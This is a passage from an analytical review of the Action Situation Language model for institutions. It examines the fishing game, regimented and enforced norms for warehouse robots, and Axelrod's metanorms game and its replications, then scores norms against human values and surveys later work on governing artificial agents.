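The utilities in the fishing game are assumptions, and changing them can reverse the forecast. If losing a fight lowered utility by 1 instead of 6, and the lesser spot were worth 2 instead of 5, a fight at the better spot would be worth about 3.1 to Bob, more than the lesser spot. Alice would have even more reason to fight. Both would go to the better spot and stay, and the probability of violence would rise from 0 to 1 without any change in the rules. A real community would have to estimate these utilities before it could rely on the forecast, and people may not agree on how bad it is to lose a fight.

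Multiple equilibria are easier to deal with. The program could list every equilibrium of each small table, or at least describe the range when there are infinitely many, and report the best and worst outcomes for the community. For the evenly matched fishers, it would show that the default rules can lead to either peace or frequent fights. That would be more useful to people deciding on a regulation than a single number when they cannot see how it was chosen.

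A deeper objection is that the Nash forecasts assume players who calculate perfectly, whereas Ostrom favoured bounded rationality for dilemmas like these. Epstein, Villamayor-Tomas and Schoon, in *Institutional analysis*, note that boundedly rational people rely on rules of thumb such as satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. They also cite laboratory and field studies in which people cooperated at high levels when they could communicate, vote on their rules or punish one another. Talking beforehand would not change the Nash forecast for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it does not alter the payoffs.

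The choice of decision model affects both the predicted outcome under the default rules and the estimated benefit of a regulation. Suppose Alice and Bob both follow a rule of thumb, which is to cooperate first and then copy the other's last move. Under the default rules, they cooperate throughout and earn 18 each. Banning a third defection then has no effect, because nobody defects. Under the Nash forecast, the same ban earns each player 3 extra points.

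Montes and colleagues reply that their model is agnostic about how agents decide, so the user can replace the Nash equilibrium with another concept. I think this fairly defends the engine but only partly answers the objection. Even with a different solution concept in step 2, players still look ahead to the end of the game, which boundedly rational people may fail to do. To model such people, a user would need to write a different procedure for moving through the tree.

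Montes and colleagues mention the correlated equilibrium as one alternative. In this equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action through a shared signal, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Kaivanto (2018) used this concept to analyse lotteries for fishing sites in a generalised version of the 1994 book's site-assignment game. He found that such a lottery is self-enforcing where the sites differ little in yield, because each fisher does best to work the allotted site if the others do the same.

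In the two-spot game, whether fishers obey the lottery also depends on their strengths. If two evenly matched fishers would choose at random when they met, the one sent to the lesser spot gets 5 by obeying and only about 2.6 by going to the better spot, so obeying is better. With the published strengths, Alice would go to the better spot even if the lottery sent her to the lesser one, because she knows Bob would give way.

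Montes and colleagues do not compare any of these forecasts with the behaviour of real fishers or laboratory participants, and nobody else seems to have done so. A field comparison could use the work of Gardner and Ostrom, who applied their idea of rule reform to actual fishing rules from Malaysia, India, Brazil, Turkey and Canada. It would be even simpler to pay pairs of people to play the fishing game in a laboratory, with the published strengths and utilities, and count the fights. The exact solution predicts no fights, while the published strategies predict a fight in about half the games.

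## Can the model help govern artificial agents by norms?

Artificial agents suit the model better than fishers do in one respect. An operator can often control exactly which actions a software agent can take, whereas a village cannot easily stop a boat from leaving the shore. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems call a norm regimented if agents cannot break it because the system makes the forbidden action unavailable. Agents can break a non-regimented norm, but they risk detection and punishment. Montes and colleagues show how to write both kinds in ASL.

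### Writing norms as rules

Suppose some warehouse robots can enter a narrow aisle, wait outside it or go and charge. The operator can ban them from entering while the aisle is occupied with a choice rule that removes the action:

```
rule(warehouse, choice, 1,
  if role(R,robot) then ~can(R,enter)
  where [occupied(aisle)]).
```

An obligation is a ban on every alternative. This rule makes a robot with a low battery charge:

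```
rule(warehouse, choice, 1,
  if role(R,robot) then ~can(R,Action)
  where [low_battery(R), member(Action,[enter,wait])]).
```

The general template in the article only requires that `Action` differ from the obliged action, without listing the alternatives. In standard Prolog, that test fails when `Action` has no value yet, so listing the alternatives is safer.

A norm that robots can break is a control rule with a random punishment:

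```
rule(warehouse, control, 1,
  if does(R,enter)
  then [fined(R) withProb 0.6, unfined(R) withProb 0.4]
  where [occupied(aisle)]).
```

The user then subtracts the fine from the robot's utility at every ending where `fined(R)` holds. If entering early is worth 3 to a robot, the fine must exceed 3 / 0.6 = 5 to deter it. Recording the fine as a separate fact preserves the robot's ordinary earnings. If the rule changed the robot's payoff directly, the engine would drop any default rule that also changed it in that round.

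Regimented norms also have pitfalls. A choice rule depends only on the current state and applies to one agent at a time, so the first rule above doesn't stop two robots from entering an empty aisle at the same moment. The operator would need a control rule for that combination of actions. Obligations can also conflict. If one rule obliges a robot to charge and another obliges it to wait, each bans the action the other requires, and the robot can do nothing. Giving one rule a higher priority helps only if that rule also explicitly restores its own action.

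The forecast also assumes that the robots cannot take an action that a choice rule removes. If a robot takes one anyway, the game tree has no branch for what happens next.

### The norms and metanorms games

The fine in the third rule is automatic, but in many communities somebody has to impose the punishment and is left worse off for doing so. Montes and colleagues model this with two games that the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986.

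In the norms game, a player can defect, which earns them 3 and costs everyone else 1. A watcher notices with probability 0.6 and can then punish the defector, who loses 9. Punishing costs the watcher 2. The metanorms game adds a second watcher. If the first watcher lets a defection pass, the second notices with probability 0.6 and can punish the first, at the same cost and with the same penalty. The metanorms game has six endings:

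| What happens | Player | First watcher | Second watcher | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player does not defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody notices the defection | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.40 |
| The first watcher punishes the player | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| The first watcher lets it pass and the second does not notice | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.24 |
| The second watcher punishes the first | 3 | −10 | −3 | 0 |
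| Both watchers let it pass | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.36 |

The player defects and nobody punishes anyone, which is also the forecast without the second watcher. Working backwards explains why. When the second watcher chooses, they have already lost 1 from the defection, and punishing would raise their loss to 3, so they do nothing. The first watcher expects this and faces the same comparison, so they do nothing either, and the player can safely defect.

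The penalties are large enough to deter defection. If the second watcher were certain to punish, the first watcher would lose 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 on average by letting a defection pass, but only 3 by punishing it. The first watcher would therefore punish, and defecting would be worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 6 = −2.4 to the player. The threat fails because the last watcher has no reason to carry it out, and this would still be true if a third or fourth watcher were added.

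If the watchers are programs, the operator can solve this with a regimented obligation, using a choice rule to remove the first watcher's option to let a defection pass. The player would then stop defecting, and the second watcher would be unnecessary. Human watchers would need a reason to punish, such as a bounty of 3 for each punishment, which nobody would collect in equilibrium. A real bounty might encourage false accusations, which the model does not include as an action.

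It is less clear that this community should want the norm. With three people, the defector gains 3 and the other two lose 1 each, so a defection raises total earnings by 1. A user who measured the total would therefore conclude that preventing defection does harm. In Axelrod's version, which has 20 agents, a defection lowers the total by 16.

### Why Axelrod's simulations gave a different answer

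Axelrod used the same payoffs and concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) explain in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* that the agents in this simulation do not work backwards from the end of a game. Each has a level of boldness, which determines the risk of being seen that it will accept, and a level of vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave extra copies and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations. Axelrod ran each version five times for 100 generations. The norms game gave inconsistent results, but the metanorms game established the norm every time.

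Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once agents become very timid, they defect only when others are unlikely to see them. Others are then just as unlikely to see a failure to punish, so vengefulness is no longer an advantage and declines, and eventually bold agents prosper again.

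The result also depended on the payoffs. When Galan and Izquierdo made both the penalty for failing to punish and the cost of imposing it ten times smaller, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. The larger reward made agents a little bolder, so defections and failures to punish them were easier to see.

Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports Axelrod's results but disagrees with Galan and Izquierdo on one point. They argued that the norm probably could not last unless agents were as inclined to punish those who let defectors off as to punish defectors themselves. *The evolution of metanorms* separated the two tendencies and found that this link was unnecessary. I would trust this finding more, because it comes from a test rather than an argument.

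The ASL forecast differs from Axelrod's mainly because its players behave differently. The second watcher in the game tree punishes only if doing so benefits it at that moment, whereas a vengeful agent in Axelrod's simulation punishes even when doing so leaves it worse off. Vengefulness can spread in the simulation if vengeful agents still do better than the rest.

Which model is the better guide to a group of artificial agents therefore depends on how the agents choose their actions. Agents that plan ahead to maximise their own reward resemble the players in the game tree. If an operator repeatedly copies the agents that have done well and discards the others, the group is closer to Axelrod's simulation. ASL could hardly reproduce that simulation, however, because 20 agents simultaneously choosing between two actions produce over a million combinations in a single round.

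### Judging norms by human values

An operator who can predict the outcome of a set of norms still needs a way to judge whether that outcome is good. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), a doctoral thesis supervised by Sierra and Osman, proposes judging norms by how far their consequences satisfy chosen human values. It follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who held that a value such as benevolence is expressed through goals. For each value *v*, the user writes a function *f_v* that scores every ending of the game from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour). The alignment of a set of norms with that value is the expected score.

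On this view, a norm is good or bad only because of what it leads to. Montes contrasts this with deontological ethics, in which a norm can be moral in itself.

An earlier method by Montes and Sierra treated norms as adjustable numbers, such as a minimum voting age, and searched automatically for the best settings. Adding another regulation meant running the whole search again. ASL lets a user judge many more kinds of rule, including bans that apply only in certain circumstances and rules that create new roles.

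Montes tested the approach on the fishing game, with Alice always in the role of announcer. These are the scores from Alice's point of view:

| Value and what it means to Alice | Default | First-in-time | First-to-announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality: both fishers earn similar amounts | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Achievement: she earns a lot | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Power: she wins fights and races | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
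| Benevolence: there are no fights or races | −0.02 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conformity: she keeps to her announcement | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.09 | 0.09 | 3.84 |

First-to-announce has the highest sum. First-in-time ranks below the default rules, although the 2022 article praised it for preventing violence. It ranks lower because the benevolence function penalizes a race as much as a fight. First-in-time always produces a race, so it scores −1, while the default rules produce a fight half the time and score about 0. If only fights counted, first-in-time would score 1 for benevolence and its sum would rise to 2.09, well above the default.

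The error in the published fishing equilibrium also affects the default column. In the exact solution, Alice takes the better spot and Bob takes the other, as they do when Alice announces first. The default rules should therefore match first-to-announce on every value except conformity, and their values should sum to 2.84. The remaining difference comes entirely from Alice keeping her word, which she can only do under rules that include an announcement.

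In the thesis, an agent can also estimate how another agent would score the same rules. For example, Alice assumes that Bob judges his achievement by how much he earns compared with her. She estimates his scores as −0.57 for the default, −0.73 for first-in-time and 0.13 for first-to-announce, so she expects him to welcome first-to-announce. But with the exact solution, the default would also score 0.13, and Bob would have no reason to prefer a change.

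Scoring three given sets of rules is much easier than finding the best possible set. Montes acknowledges that ASL is not connected to any tool for automatic search. Ten optional rules give 1,024 possible combinations, and the program would have to build and solve a game for each. Varying the priority threshold would generate only 11 of these combinations, even if each rule had a different priority.

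Serramià and colleagues, whose work Montes reviews, have automated the search by computing the set of norms that best serves a ranking of values. Their users must specify in advance which values each norm supports, whereas ASL can compute this from the predicted outcomes. Montes, Osman and Sierra also set out their general view of norms and values in a 2023 position paper with Marija Slavkovik.

### What self-government would require

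Agents in an ASL game can follow or break rules, but they cannot propose new ones. Montes hopes that agents will eventually negotiate over norms, using their estimates of each other's values to make proposals that others might accept. The thesis provides the estimates but no bargaining strategies.

The model also lacks a link between situations, such as a village meeting and the fishery whose rules it sets. Montes and colleagues suggest that ASL could describe the meeting too, and that its outcome could add rules to the fishery, but they leave this to future work.

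Users can already approximate a vote on proposals written in advance. A control rule can record the result as a fact, such as `adopted(race)`, and other rules can be written to apply only when that fact holds. Voters would then take each proposal's predicted effects into account. Suppose Alice and Bob vote on first-in-time before leaving the shore. With the exact solution, the change leaves Alice worse off and Bob better off, so Alice blocks it if both votes are needed, but it passes if Bob can decide alone.

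This trick would not work for first-to-announce, because the engine assigns the announcer's role before play begins. It also cannot handle a proposal that nobody thought of beforehand.

Real situations also affect each other in less direct ways. McGinnis warns that analysts who change a factor in one action situation must also include the relevant changes in closely related ones. For example, if a village spends its fines on more guards, the chance of detection rises on other fishing grounds too. An ASL user would have to notice this and update each description by hand.

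Other formal work covers parts of the problem. Research on institutions that govern other institutions represents higher-level norms that specify which lower-level norms are acceptable, and compositional game theory builds large games by connecting smaller ones. ASL joins rounds within one game but cannot connect separate descriptions.

### Later and parallel work

The fullest later use of ASL is Montes's own thesis. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have similar aims but use other methods.

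*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) comes closest to supplying agents that propose rules. Its agents run on language models and share a renewable resource. They propose norms in ordinary language, vote on them and enforce them, and they also learn from agents who earn more. But a norm like "take only what you need" does not determine a game tree, so someone would have to translate it into ASL before the engine could forecast its effects. A language model might do this, though a mistranslation would produce a forecast for the wrong rule.

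Like ASL, *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* is intended to answer what-if questions about proposed policies. Its simulations can include many varied agents, which could make it more practical for large communities. However, its forecasts depend on how the simulated agents behave.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) puts institutions inside each agent's utility function. It uses Ostrom's eight design principles, which include clear boundaries, monitoring and sanctions, and gives an action *a* this normative utility:

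```
sum over principles m of  w_m × f(compliance of a with m)
  − sum over principles m of  r_m × P(sanction | m)
```

Here *w_m* is the weight of a principle and *r_m* is the severity of its sanction. As written, the second sum does not depend on *a*, so an agent faces the same expected sanction whatever it does, and the sanction cannot deter it from any action. In ASL, by contrast, a punishment follows from a particular action, and its probability can depend on what a watcher chooses to do.

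*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that governing AI agents requires explicit institutions that work independently of how each agent is built. It draws on older research into multi-agent systems, such as AMELI, a program that mediates between agents while they interact and applies sanctions when they break the rules. For the connection to Ostrom, it cites MAIA, the earlier simulation framework.

An operator could use ASL to compare several penalties before deployment and then have AMELI apply the chosen one. But the operator would have to write the norms twice, once for each system, and a difference between the two versions could make ASL's forecast wrong.
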